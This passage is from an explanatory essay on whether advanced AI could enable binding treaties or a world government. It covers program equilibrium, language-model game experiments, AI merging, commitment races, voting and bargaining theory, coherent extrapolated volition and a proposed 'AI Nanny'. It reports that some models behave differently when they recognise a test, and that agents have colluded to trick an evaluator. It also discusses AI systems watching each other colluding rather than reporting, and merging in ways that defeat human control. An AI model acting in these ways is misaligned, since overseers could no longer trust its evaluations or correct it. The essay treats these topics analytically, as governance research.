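AI systems are already fairly good at legal argument. Researchers anonymously entered AI-written briefs in the 2025 Jessup competition, a mock trial in international law, and the briefs earned average to superior scores, though judges found their substantive analysis weaker than their organisation. It is less certain that an agent would keep following a treaty. Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, and the reasoning a model writes out may not be what produced its decision. State B's agents could therefore pass an inspection by state A and still break the treaty. B could also retrain or replace its agents, so A can rely on B's promise only as far as it can detect such changes.

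### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists have studied a purer form of commitment, in which each side acts through a program that the other side's program can read. They usually use the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
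| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

A gets more by defecting whatever B does (5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects). B is in the same position, so both defect and get 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

Now suppose each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's code before it acts. One simple program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair of programs is an equilibrium. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for such pairs in 2004.

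This equilibrium is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Two states whose engineers worked separately would never produce identical systems.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues replaced the test for identical code with a test of behaviour. Their program FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its rules of proof yield only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

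The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove, and so on. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, settles which one occurs. It applies to formal systems that include ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" about some statement, it can also prove the statement itself.

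Let *P* be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.

1. If the system could prove *P*, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates.
2. Each would then cooperate, because its code tells it to, and *P* would be true.
3. The system can work out steps 1 and 2 from the code, so it can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove *P*.
5. Each FairBot finds the proof, and both cooperate.

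The two FairBots do not have to be copies of each other and can be written in different programming languages. A player who switches away from FairBot cannot get more than 3 against the other player's FairBot, so this pair is an equilibrium too.

FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which, before cooperating, also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against a program that always cooperates.

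Real programs cannot search for proofs forever. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* shows that two programs that only consider proofs up to a certain length still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) checked results of this kind with Lean, a computer system for verifying proofs, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. The overview *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that this cooperation works in a game played only once. It could therefore matter for a first strike, which may leave no second round.

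### Tests with language models

So far, programs have been able to prove things about each other only when their designers made them easy to reason about. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) recalls an open tournament in 2013 in which programs of any kind received each other's code. The programs that tried to analyze this code did so badly that the top three entries were ones that ignored it and played at random. Some researchers now use language models to read and judge the other side's program, an approach that *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes as a practical form of program equilibrium.

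Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand such programs. They showed the models 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the code had no comments or informative program names, and 84 per cent when every name in the code was scrambled. That is impressive, but few governments would trust a treaty inspector with a 12 per cent error rate.

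The researchers then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs for a repeated dilemma with the payoffs in the table above. Each copy wrote ten programs in turn and could read its opponent's previous one. Some copies had instructions to maximise their points without deceiving anyone, some to deceive where it helped, and some simply to maximise their points. Readable code did not reliably favour honesty. In a simulation where successful types spread, both the honest and the deceptive types were stable, and in a more complicated game about collecting coins, the plain maximisers took over. After the first round, the programs relied less on the opponent's code and more on how the opponent had played, so some of the cooperation probably came from repetition.

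Glass used strategies written in plain prose instead of code. One player had some money and had to either split it equally with the other player or keep it all. A language model read both players' strategies and decided what the first player's strategy required. Of nine strategies, the one that shared only with those who would share with it came first. Always sharing came eighth, and always keeping the money came last. The payoffs favored generosity, because a player gained about as much from receiving one share as it lost by giving five. Seven of the nine strategies also shared on some condition, so cooperators rarely met a player that always kept the money.

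*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of restoring cooperation. Six models played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. Without any of these methods, all six models, reasoning or not, defected throughout.

Mediators and contracts helped most. A player could let a mediator with a published plan choose its move. In the dilemma above, the mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then never leaves a player worse off than choosing its own move. Under a contract, players transfer points to each other depending on their moves. If a lone defector had to transfer 3 points to its partner, it would end up with 2 and the partner with 3, so each player would do better by cooperating whatever the other did.

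Cooperation became more common under these arrangements when successful models replaced less successful ones, so it did not depend on naive players. But the rules of the game guaranteed the payments and the mediator's conduct. States would have such a guarantee only if verification or treaty-following agents provided it.

### Merging two systems into one

Two AI systems might go further and combine. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared them to two companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each has secrets. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to get managers to serve the owners. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive to AIs than to companies, because two AIs could create a third to pursue both their goals.

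In later discussions, the merger happens in stages. The two systems agree on a design, build the successor in a place both can watch, gradually hand over their resources, and shut down. The design would have to ensure that cheating during the handover would only help the other system.

The successor needs a rule for weighing the two goals. Suppose A's goal has a weight of 0.6 and B's has 0.4. A piece of land that could add 5 to A's goal or 10 to B's would go to B, because 0.4 × 10 is more than 0.6 × 5. If the land could add 8 to A's goal instead of 5, it would go to A. The weights would probably reflect bargaining strength. *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AIs, accepts that compromises give more to those with more power, however unfair that seems.

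Merging would remove the commitment problem, since no separate B would exist next year to break the deal. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* predicts that options like merging will let AIs coordinate much more easily than people can, and on a larger scale.

Today's AI systems cannot merge in this way, and they may never have explicit goals that anyone could add together. Supporters reply that two systems could still build a successor whose values were a compromise, and that self-improving systems may end up with explicit goals. Merging also conflicts with human control, because a system that lets its owners shut it down or change it would be hard to merge with one that does not. Governments would also have to agree to the merger, and a government that thought it weighted the goals unfairly could keep its own machine and compete.

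### Swapped systems, hidden systems and loopholes

All these arrangements fail if the system that acts is not the one the other side inspected. Duclaux and colleagues considered players who can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently. They proved that the stable outcomes are then those of the original game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both players defect. Testing a system's behaviour has the same weakness, because the system may act differently in situations the tests did not cover.

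Imperfect inspection can still deter cheating. Suppose inspectors have a probability *d* of catching a swap in time for the other side to defect as well. In the dilemma above, a cheat would expect 1 × *d* + 5 × (1 − *d*), compared with 3 from honesty. Cheating is therefore the better choice only if the inspectors catch fewer than half of all swaps. If a lone defector could get 50 instead of 5, they would have to catch about 96 per cent to deter cheating. The reward for cheating on a treaty about superintelligence might be power over everyone else, and then even very good inspectors might not be enough.

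A state could also leave the declared system alone and build another in secret. Monitoring equipment in a known data centre would not detect a secret one. Training a leading system takes so many chips and so much electricity that it would be hard to hide, but running a finished copy takes much less.

States could also use loopholes to evade a treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* gives the example of a state that routes a forbidden task through agents in a government department that the treaty does not cover. A treaty could cover all of a state's agents, or every agent on its territory, though this would raise new legal questions. Agents could also follow a treaty's purpose, not just its wording. Current models cannot reliably find hidden flaws in legal frameworks, according to one study the article cites. A superintelligence probably could, which would help states close gaps before they signed a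 treaty and find others to exploit afterwards.

### The race to commit first

An AI that can make a binding promise can also bind itself to an unreasonable demand. In the province example, both sides prefer peace if A's share is between 50 and 70. Suppose A commits to accepting nothing below 69. If B learns of this before making its own commitment, its best response is to take 31. If B instead commits first, to accepting nothing below 49, A's best response is to take 51. Each side gets 18 more by committing first than by committing second, so both hurry. If both commit before either hears what the other has done, their demands add up to 118, more than the 100 available, and they fight.

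*A high-level model of AI bargaining*, which DiGiovanni wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AIs, Alice and Bob, that want the same resource. When they bargain, each reports its demand and what it will do if talks fail. They either agree on a division or lock in incompatible demands, in which case each does what it said it would.

Each AI has a program that makes these decisions, and bargaining begins once both know which program the other has committed to. Before then, an AI can at any time commit to limits on its own program, open or close the channels through which it would learn of the other's commitments, or prepare, for example by thinking longer or developing better ways to commit.

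A negotiator can have good reason to block messages from the other side. Suppose Alice wants to adopt a sophisticated program but cannot yet commit to it credibly. Bob might use the delay to commit to a high demand, but only if he expects Alice to hear about it and give way. Alice can remove that incentive by refusing to listen until she is ready to commit. Bob can do the same, and then neither knows what the other has committed to.

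Programs can also make their demands conditional, though this does not guarantee that the demands will be moderate. In DiGiovanni's example, Alice demands everything if she can prove that Bob would eventually give in. Otherwise she accepts no less than half, and fights if they disagree. More usefully, an AI could add a clause committing it to renegotiate if its demand clashed with the demand of a rival that had a similar clause. In the province example, the clause could replace war with a 60-40 split. Both AIs would need the clause before they locked in their demands, and it would have to avoid rewarding whichever AI had demanded more.

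Program equilibrium does not prevent the race, because it allows too many outcomes. *Policy-Conditioned Policies* notes that programs can sustain any feasible division that gives each side at least what it could secure alone. Splits of 69 to 31 and 51 to 49 are both enforceable, and the players may back different splits. DiGiovanni therefore does not assume that Alice and Bob will reach an equilibrium or predict each other correctly.

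He assumes that there are only two agents, that each knows the other's strength and resolve, and that every commitment is credible. The model also leaves out the human developers, who might train their systems to bargain moderately. He describes how a race could happen but does not estimate how likely one is.

### Cartels and plotters

The same tools would help people who want to cooperate against everyone else. Forethought mentions price-fixing, crime rings and plots to seize power. Conspirators today risk one of them talking or cheating. A confidential AI auditor could check their loyalty without exposing the plan.

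Duclaux and colleagues treat mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as the bad outcome when AI systems are meant to watch each other for misconduct. Each system might gain by reporting the other, but both do better if neither reports than if both do. In their experiments, programs that could see more of each other colluded more. They also cite reports on recent incidents involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents worked together to trick an evaluator and some ended their own runs to get information for others.

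Forethought replies that the benefits of better coordination are very large, that society could also use it against conspirators, and that someone will almost certainly build these tools anyway. It sees little danger in open systems that help groups reach decisions. But rivals who want to limit their weapons need confidential systems, which plotters could also use. Small groups with clear shared interests often organise more easily than the public, and they may get the tools first. Forethought considers it an open question whether the benefits outweigh the harms overall.

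### A substitute for world government, or a form of it

A network of such agreements could do much of what Hobbes wanted from a sovereign. But each state would have to obey only the treaties it had signed, so the network would not be a world government.

The network would also have gaps, because a treaty does not bind states or small armed groups that have not signed it. The members could act together against these outsiders, but they would then be governing people who had not agreed to their rules.

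If B can withdraw from a treaty whenever it likes, A still has reason to fear that B will leave as soon as it is stronger. If nobody can withdraw, the promises hold, but members may be unable to correct a bad treaty. Power would also pass to whoever interprets the treaties. If every army depended on agents that followed the rulings of one tribunal, that tribunal could overrule any government.

Bostrom's idea of a singleton might include a web of treaties that nobody could leave or defeat, for the same reason that it includes a shared moral code. A merged successor that controlled all the parties' resources would be a clearer case. If it also made and enforced law for everyone, it would be a world government that machines had founded by contract.

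Treaties could let members leave after a period of notice. This would work if power shifted slowly, because the other members would have time to rearm or negotiate compensation. But if a state could gain an overwhelming lead within months of leaving, its rivals would have a reason to attack before the notice period ended. Faster AI progress therefore strengthens the case for agreements that nobody can leave, which are also the ones that most resemble a world government.

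## Whether conflicting human interests can be combined

The argument's second premise is that human interests are compatible enough for one programme to serve them all. A world government would have to settle questions that treaties can leave open, such as who may own what and which customs the law protects.

How far conflicting interests can be combined depends on what people are fighting about. Suppose two clans quarrel over a plan to dam a river. The conflict comes from error if one clan wrongly believes the dam would flood its village. It comes from scarcity if both clans need the water in a dry year and there is not enough. It is about rank if each wants to be the leading clan in the valley and sees control of the dam as proof of it. It is about values if one clan holds the river sacred and thinks it wrong to dam it.

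Most real quarrels mix several of these. A superintelligence could probably greatly reduce error by forecasting floods better than either clan, and scarcity by finding more water. But no forecast can make both clans first in the valley, and more water would not help people who object to the dam itself.

### How much disagreement better reasoning would remove

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse accept that much apparent moral disagreement comes from errors of fact or reasoning, but they do not expect people to end up with the same values once those errors are corrected. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences, and better forecasts could bring them to agree. Other people reason badly from principles they share, and would admit the mistake if someone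 pointed it out.

One of their reasons is that people agree today on goods such as health and wealth because these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks getting what you want matters will both support curing a disease. But if technology could give each of them exactly the life they had in mind, they would choose different lives. The first might aim for undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires, which the second would think a poor life.

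Social pressure also hides disagreement. The Mormon Church, for example, gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government, after its president reported a divine revelation. And few people have thought about ethics for long. Small differences between their views could grow with further thought, just as two walkers who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

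People might also ignore their machine advisers' conclusions. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to act on it rather than whether it is mistaken. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a superintelligent moral adviser's task to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

Their main argument is meant to work whether or not objective moral truths exist. If such truths exist, most people might well find them alien, and could decline to act on them or avoid learning them. If they don't exist, people who start from different intuitions have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians, and so wanted as much happiness as possible, would have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences are best, and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

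MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether humanity would reach a future close to the best one possible, which is a very demanding test. A government that people of many outlooks could live under needs much less agreement, and shared support for health, safety and plenty might be enough for a long time. But their argument matters for a government meant to last indefinitely, because if they are right, the people it governs would disagree more as their powers increased.

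### Coherent extrapolated volition

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky hoped that people's wishes would conflict less if a machine looked beyond what they currently ask for. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would not really help, because he would have asked for box B if he had known. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence should act on what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together.

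The third condition deals with desires that people disown. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred, but says he is protecting others and believes that nobody should kill out of hatred. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's extrapolated wishes because the person Fred hopes to become would be horrified by it. This reason would not apply if Fred were content with his hatred.

The machine would need a complete readout of each person's brain, or at least a rough model of their mind, and a procedure for working out how that mind would develop. Yudkowsky suggested three measures of how far to trust the result:

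- **Spread** is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. Fred might turn out either way, depending on chance.
- **Muddle** is how far the wish contradicts itself. Fred would refuse a banana if he got one, and complain if he did not.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the present Fred.

The machine would weigh how strong and clear people's preferences were, as well as how many people held them. A weak, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might therefore lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. The machine would need more agreement to steer the world towards a specific outcome than to prevent one. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, it would call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down instead of guessing.

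These precautions make the method safer but also limit what it can achieve. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, has the machine do only what most existing people would predictably want in common. For example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips. Such agreement could be enough to rule out catastrophes, but it would not settle a tax code or a border. Yudkowsky thought that people might like to live under a small set of background rules that anyone could learn, and he did not want a machine to optimise every detail of their lives.

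He meant the method as a first step, which could work out from humanity's extrapolated will what system to build next and then replace itself with that system. Within two days of writing the essay, he was doubting whether his rules for weighing people's wishes belonged in the first version, because a rule of compromise is very hard to remove if everyone has to compromise on removing it. The programmers would still have chosen the procedure that produced any later version. They would have to decide, for instance, how much weight to give a person's first intuitions against simpler and more general principles, and different choices could lead to different results.

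Trust is also a problem. Yudkowsky wrote that among humans, if a person has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept that disagreement as final, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following the person's deeper wishes while that person protests. He thought that different precautions apply to machines. But a citizen who protested against a machine's policy would hear the same claim that the politician makes, and could not check it.

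### A machine that drafts common ground

Machines can work with the opinions people state, though nobody can yet model people's idealised selves. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested a system of language models they named the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. The study's 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, mostly in groups of about five.

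1. Each member privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system put forward the statements that did best in a simulated election.
3. The members ranked these statements and wrote criticisms of the winner.
4. The system used the criticisms to write revised statements, which the members ranked again.

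In one experiment, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, a fellow participant who could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The machine wrote somewhat longer statements, but people still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers controlled for length. The human mediators were not professionals, so the result is only weak evidence of how the machine would compare with an experienced diplomat.

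Agreement within groups also increased. The researchers measured it by subtracting the share of members on one side of a question from the share on the other, so a group split 80 to 20 scored 60. That score rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the proportion in unanimous agreement rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. The 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions showed no such change. Groups that had preferred the human mediator's statement converged similarly, which suggests that much of the effect came from mediation itself.

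Minorities made up 29 per cent of the groups on average. Their opinions had a proportional weight of 0.29 in the machine's first statements and a higher weight of 0.36 in the revised ones. Even so, people's views moved more often towards the majority than away from it.

The researchers then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. After deliberation, support for trying to reduce the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making asylum easier to get rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change. In about 60 per cent of discussions in the earlier groups, people said their view had not changed.

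This is encouraging evidence about disagreements where people have not yet heard each other out, but much weaker evidence about conflicts between enemies. The researchers screened the questions to avoid provoking offensive comments, and nobody stood to lose land, money or power by endorsing a statement. The machine could not check facts, so a misinformed group could get a misinformed statement. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* praises the findings but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic debate. A follow-up essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, notes that there has been relatively little empirical work on how well language models perform such tasks.

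### Votes that go round in circles

Even a machine that knew everyone's opinions perfectly would need a rule for combining them. The Habermas Machine used a ranked vote, counted so that near-identical statements did not split their support. But no voting rule avoids every problem, and majority rule can fail with only three groups.

Suppose a world parliament has three blocs of equal size and must spend a windfall on hospitals, sea walls or cash payments.

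| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bloc 1** | Hospitals | Sea walls | Cash |
| **Bloc 2** | Sea walls | Cash | Hospitals |
| **Bloc 3** | Cash | Hospitals | Sea walls |

Blocs 1 and 3 prefer hospitals to sea walls, blocs 1 and 2 prefer sea walls to cash, and blocs 2 and 3 prefer cash to hospitals. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, so majority voting between pairs does not identify a best option.

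The order of voting then decides the result. If the parliament first chooses between hospitals and sea walls, hospitals win but then lose to cash. If it starts with sea walls and cash, hospitals win in the end, and if it starts with cash and hospitals, sea walls win. A machine that controlled only the order of the votes could therefore produce any of the three outcomes.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. When there are at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking while meeting three conditions:

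- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always prevails.

Even a superintelligence could not design a voting system with all these properties, because the proof covers every possible rule, including those nobody has thought of yet.

Despite the theorem, a capable planner could still combine people's preferences in several ways. Majority voting produces no cycle for some sets of rankings, such as when people are choosing a tax rate and everyone prefers rates closer to their own favourite. A planner can also give up the second condition and accept that adding or removing a losing option will sometimes change the winner. And the rules Arrow considered use only the order in which people rank options, whereas a planner that understood people well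 might also know how much they cared.

### Adding up benefits

Suppose the planner could measure how much each bloc would gain from each option.

| | Hospitals | Sea walls | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bloc 1** | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| **Bloc 2** | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| **Bloc 3** | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | 17 | 19 | 12 |

The rankings are the same as before, but now there is a winner, because sea walls have the highest total. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for choosing in this way in 1955. He assumed that each person, and the planner, chooses between risky prospects in the consistent manner that decision theory requires. He also assumed that if everyone is indifferent between two prospects, the planner is too. It follows that the planner must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual benefits:

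*W* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*u*<sub>n</sub>

Here *u*<sub>1</sub> is the benefit to the first person and *w*<sub>1</sub> is the weight the planner gives it.

Harsanyi's proof does not fix the weights, and changing them can change which option wins. If the planner doubles all of Bloc 3's numbers, the totals become 24 for hospitals, 19 for sea walls and 22 for cash, so hospitals win. The blocs will then disagree about whether Bloc 3's members really feel twice as strongly or have merely used bigger numbers. A machine that understood brains could perhaps compare people's pleasure and distress on one scale. But somebody would still have to decide that pleasure and distress are what count, and people who care more about honour or salvation would object.

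A sum also leaves out who gets what. If two patients are equally ill and there is one dose of medicine, tossing a coin for it has the same expected total as giving it to the doctor's friend. In the parliament, sea walls win even though they leave Bloc 3 with nothing, and Bloc 3 may prefer to leave if it has an army.

### Bargaining from strength

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get if talks failed. In the earlier dispute over a province worth 100, war would leave A with 50 and B with 30. If A's share is *x*, the planner maximises (*x* − 50) × (70 − *x*), which gives A 60 and B 40.

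Nash's method doesn't require deciding whose feelings are stronger. If B doubled all its numbers, every product would double, and the same deal would still have the highest product. The planner needs to know only the possible deals, how each side values them, and the fallback.

The weakness of this method is that each side's share depends on its fallback, which is what it could expect after a war. Suppose A builds weapons that would leave B with only 10 after a war, without changing A's own fallback. The planner now maximises (*x* − 50) × (90 − *x*), so without any fighting, A's share rises by 10 to 70 and B's falls to 30. A world government that combined interests in this way would write the present balance of military power into its laws, and until the bargain was struck, every state would have a reason to increase the damage it could do to others.

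MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that people could use threats to bargain. Suppose Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat many of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whatever Bob does, the world is probably worse by his standards than it would have been without Alice. If people carry out even a few such threats, the harm could outweigh much of the good that bargaining does, especially if suffering matters more than happiness or takes fewer resources to produce. Scrupulous people could also lose most of what they own to unscrupulous people. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not studied threats in depth, but they think preventing them is worth a considerable sacrifice.

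A planner could ignore threats and start from a fixed fallback, such as equal shares for everyone. The strong would then have to accept less than they could take, so the planner would first need power over them.

A moral parliament would protect minorities in another way. Bostrom sketched the idea in 2009 for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The person imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be true, and the delegates bargain and vote. A world planner could adapt this by giving each outlook seats in proportion to the number of people who hold it. The planner would need a list of outlooks, a count of each one's supporters, and rules of procedure. A small religious group could then vote with other groups on trade and taxes in return for their votes to protect its day of rest.

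A bloc with 51 per cent of the seats has no need to bargain. Bostrom proposed that the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning were equal to its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes would win. Imaginary delegates can believe this, but a real majority would know it was going to win. The planner would therefore have to actually draw lots, and sometimes carry out a policy that most people had voted against. Animals and people not yet born would also have no seats unless someone decided to give them some.

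### What trade can add

These methods all work better when people want different things. Suppose blocs A and B must divide two resources, and each bloc benefits in proportion to the share it receives.

| | All of X | All of Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Value to A** | 80 | 20 |
| **Value to B** | 30 | 70 |

If blocs A and B split resources X and Y equally, each bloc gets 50. If A takes all of X and B takes all of Y, A gets 80 and B gets 70. Neither bloc has to change its values or admit a mistake, and a planner that knew what each bloc wanted could find this division at once.

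People can trade over moral aims too. If Annie cares most about recycling and Bob about litter, Bob can start recycling in return for Annie no longer dropping litter. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines a contest between animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering of wild animals, and deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild nature. Each side has a 50 per cent chance of complete victory, which it values at 100, so the contest is worth an expected 50 to each. They could compromise by letting the welfarists remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, choosing those that the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals do not depend on. If both sides valued this compromise at about 60, both would do better than in the contest.

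One arrangement can sometimes satisfy two groups with different values almost completely. A group that cares only about bliss and a group that cares mainly about wisdom could build a society of people who are both very happy and very wise. Groups with similar values can find it harder to combine their interests. Two groups that both consider worship supremely important but follow different gods have less to trade with each other than either has with environmentalists.

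If B's aim changes to "A must not have X", B no longer cares about Y. It scores 100 if A gets none of X and 0 if A gets all of it. Halving both resources still gives each bloc 50. The swap that used to help both would now give A 80 and B 0, so B refuses it. A can have all of Y along with its half of X, because B does not want Y, and this raises A's score to 60. For the same reason, A cannot trade Y for more of X. Each further tenth of X would add 8 to A's score and take 10 from B's, and A has nothing to offer in return. B would also score 100 if someone destroyed X.

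Trade also depends on both parties understanding what they agree to. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, consider a "super-persuader", a system that could talk almost any unaided person or group into almost any deal. If such a machine arranged the trades, both sides' acceptance would no longer show that both had gained.

### The case from abundance

Many people who would never change their values might still stop fighting if there were more wealth to share. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy so large that 5 per cent of it could provide everyone on Earth with $40,000 a year, as well as futuristic healthcare and entertainment. By their calculation, the world economy of 2017 would have to grow to 50 to 75 times its size, which is about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, so six doublings at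 that pace would take about two hundred years. They cite the economist Robin Hanson's view that after human-level machine intelligence, the economy could double every year or even every month.

At that level of wealth, the generosity of the powerful matters much less, as long as they are not completely indifferent. Suppose a planner cares mostly about cheap meat and only slightly about animals. It would allow factory farming in a poor world but ban it in a rich enough one, where the cost of a ban is trivial. Bostrom and colleagues call this slight concern "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. They suggest that keeping generosity above zero is more important than raising its average level.

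MacAskill and Moorhouse are less confident that wealth will make people generous. They estimate that the world's billionaires could spend about $800 billion a year without reducing their capital, but give away about $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that. Some selfish wants also have no natural limit. A person might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to own galaxies as collector's items.

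The billionaires' 6 per cent gives little reason to hope that most of the world's wealth will serve good causes, but it is promising for guaranteeing everyone a minimum standard of living. If the owners of the machines received nearly all the world's income and gave to the poor at the same rate, their gifts would cover the 5 per cent in the example. Ending poverty would remove one motive for war and make compromise easier, though political disputes would continue.

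### Goods that growth cannot multiply

Bostrom and colleagues' argument applies to values that a small share of resources can satisfy and that nobody directly opposes. Bloc B's wish that A not have X fails the second condition, as do some very common human aims.

Some desires for status conflict however wealthy everyone becomes. If ten people each want to be the richest person in town, making all of them a thousand times richer still leaves nine disappointed. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine future magnates who each want more galaxy-sized works of art than their rival. A clever planner could help by creating more kinds of contest, so that people who cannot be the richest can be the best climber or the most admired poet. This would satisfy those who want respect from people they know, but not someone who wants everybody to recognise him as the greatest.

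Competing claims to holy places are hard to reconcile for a different reason. Believers care about the place where the event happened, so a perfect copy of a shrine, which a machine could build, would not replace it. Sharing sometimes works. In the Church of the Holy Sepulchre in Jerusalem, six Christian denominations divide the space and the hours under rules inherited from the Ottoman Empire. Monks have come to blows over the details, but the denominations want to worship there, and a timetable can provide for that. It cannot satisfy a group whose faith requires that unbelievers stay out.

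Interests conflict most directly when some people want to rule others who do not want to be ruled. The desire to rule others may not be very strong in most people. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that most would rather be sure of power over their own life than take a one-in-ten chance of power over ten people's lives. A programme that guaranteed everyone control of their own affairs would suit such people well, but not the minority who want to dominate and who often command armies.

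A planner might refuse to count such desires. Harsanyi wanted to leave sadism, envy and malice out of his sum, and most people would probably approve. But then the programme no longer serves everyone's interests as they see them, and those whose aims it excludes have a reason to fight it. A believer who wants a shrine kept pure will also deny that the wish is malicious, so the planner would have to take sides on a religious question to decide what to count.

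The founders of a world government could share out offices and give regions wide powers, but there can be only one final authority over the whole world. Two powers that each want to hold that authority, or to control the machine that holds it, remain in direct conflict however rich they both become.

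## How a world government could come about

The argument's third premise is that some route leads from today's states to one authority. Hobbes thought a sovereign could arise by agreement or by conquest, and plans involving machines draw on both. Some writers want people to build a machine guardian and give it control of the world for a time. Others expect the first project that builds AGI to end up governing everyone, perhaps without planning to. An older hope is that states will federate by consent, which AI might make easier. Any of these routes would require first overcoming states that would lose power and could fight to keep it.

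### A machine guardian

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) feared that dangerous technologies would arrive before anyone knew how to build a safe superintelligence. He suggested first building a more limited machine to keep the world under control while people worked on the harder problem. It would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems across the world and control robot factories, self-driving cars and a vast number of robots.

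Its programmed goals would include:

- leaving its own goals alone, and not rapidly changing its own intelligence
- helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of things like food, water and housing
- preventing any technology that would threaten its ability to do its job
- avoiding actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance
- listening to thoughtful people who suggest that it has misread its goals
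- handing control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel meant this only as a rough sketch, and he did not rank the goals. If a strong majority wanted a technology that threatened the Nanny's control, one goal would require the Nanny to ban the technology and another would require the Nanny to allow it.

He based his case on five premises:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the rapid advance of technology.
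2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People will become less and less able to monitor technology worldwide and prevent disasters.
4. An AI Nanny is much easier to build than a technology that would reliably launch a good Singularity, his word for a runaway advance in intelligence and technology.
5. A permanent or very long ban on new technologies is undesirable.

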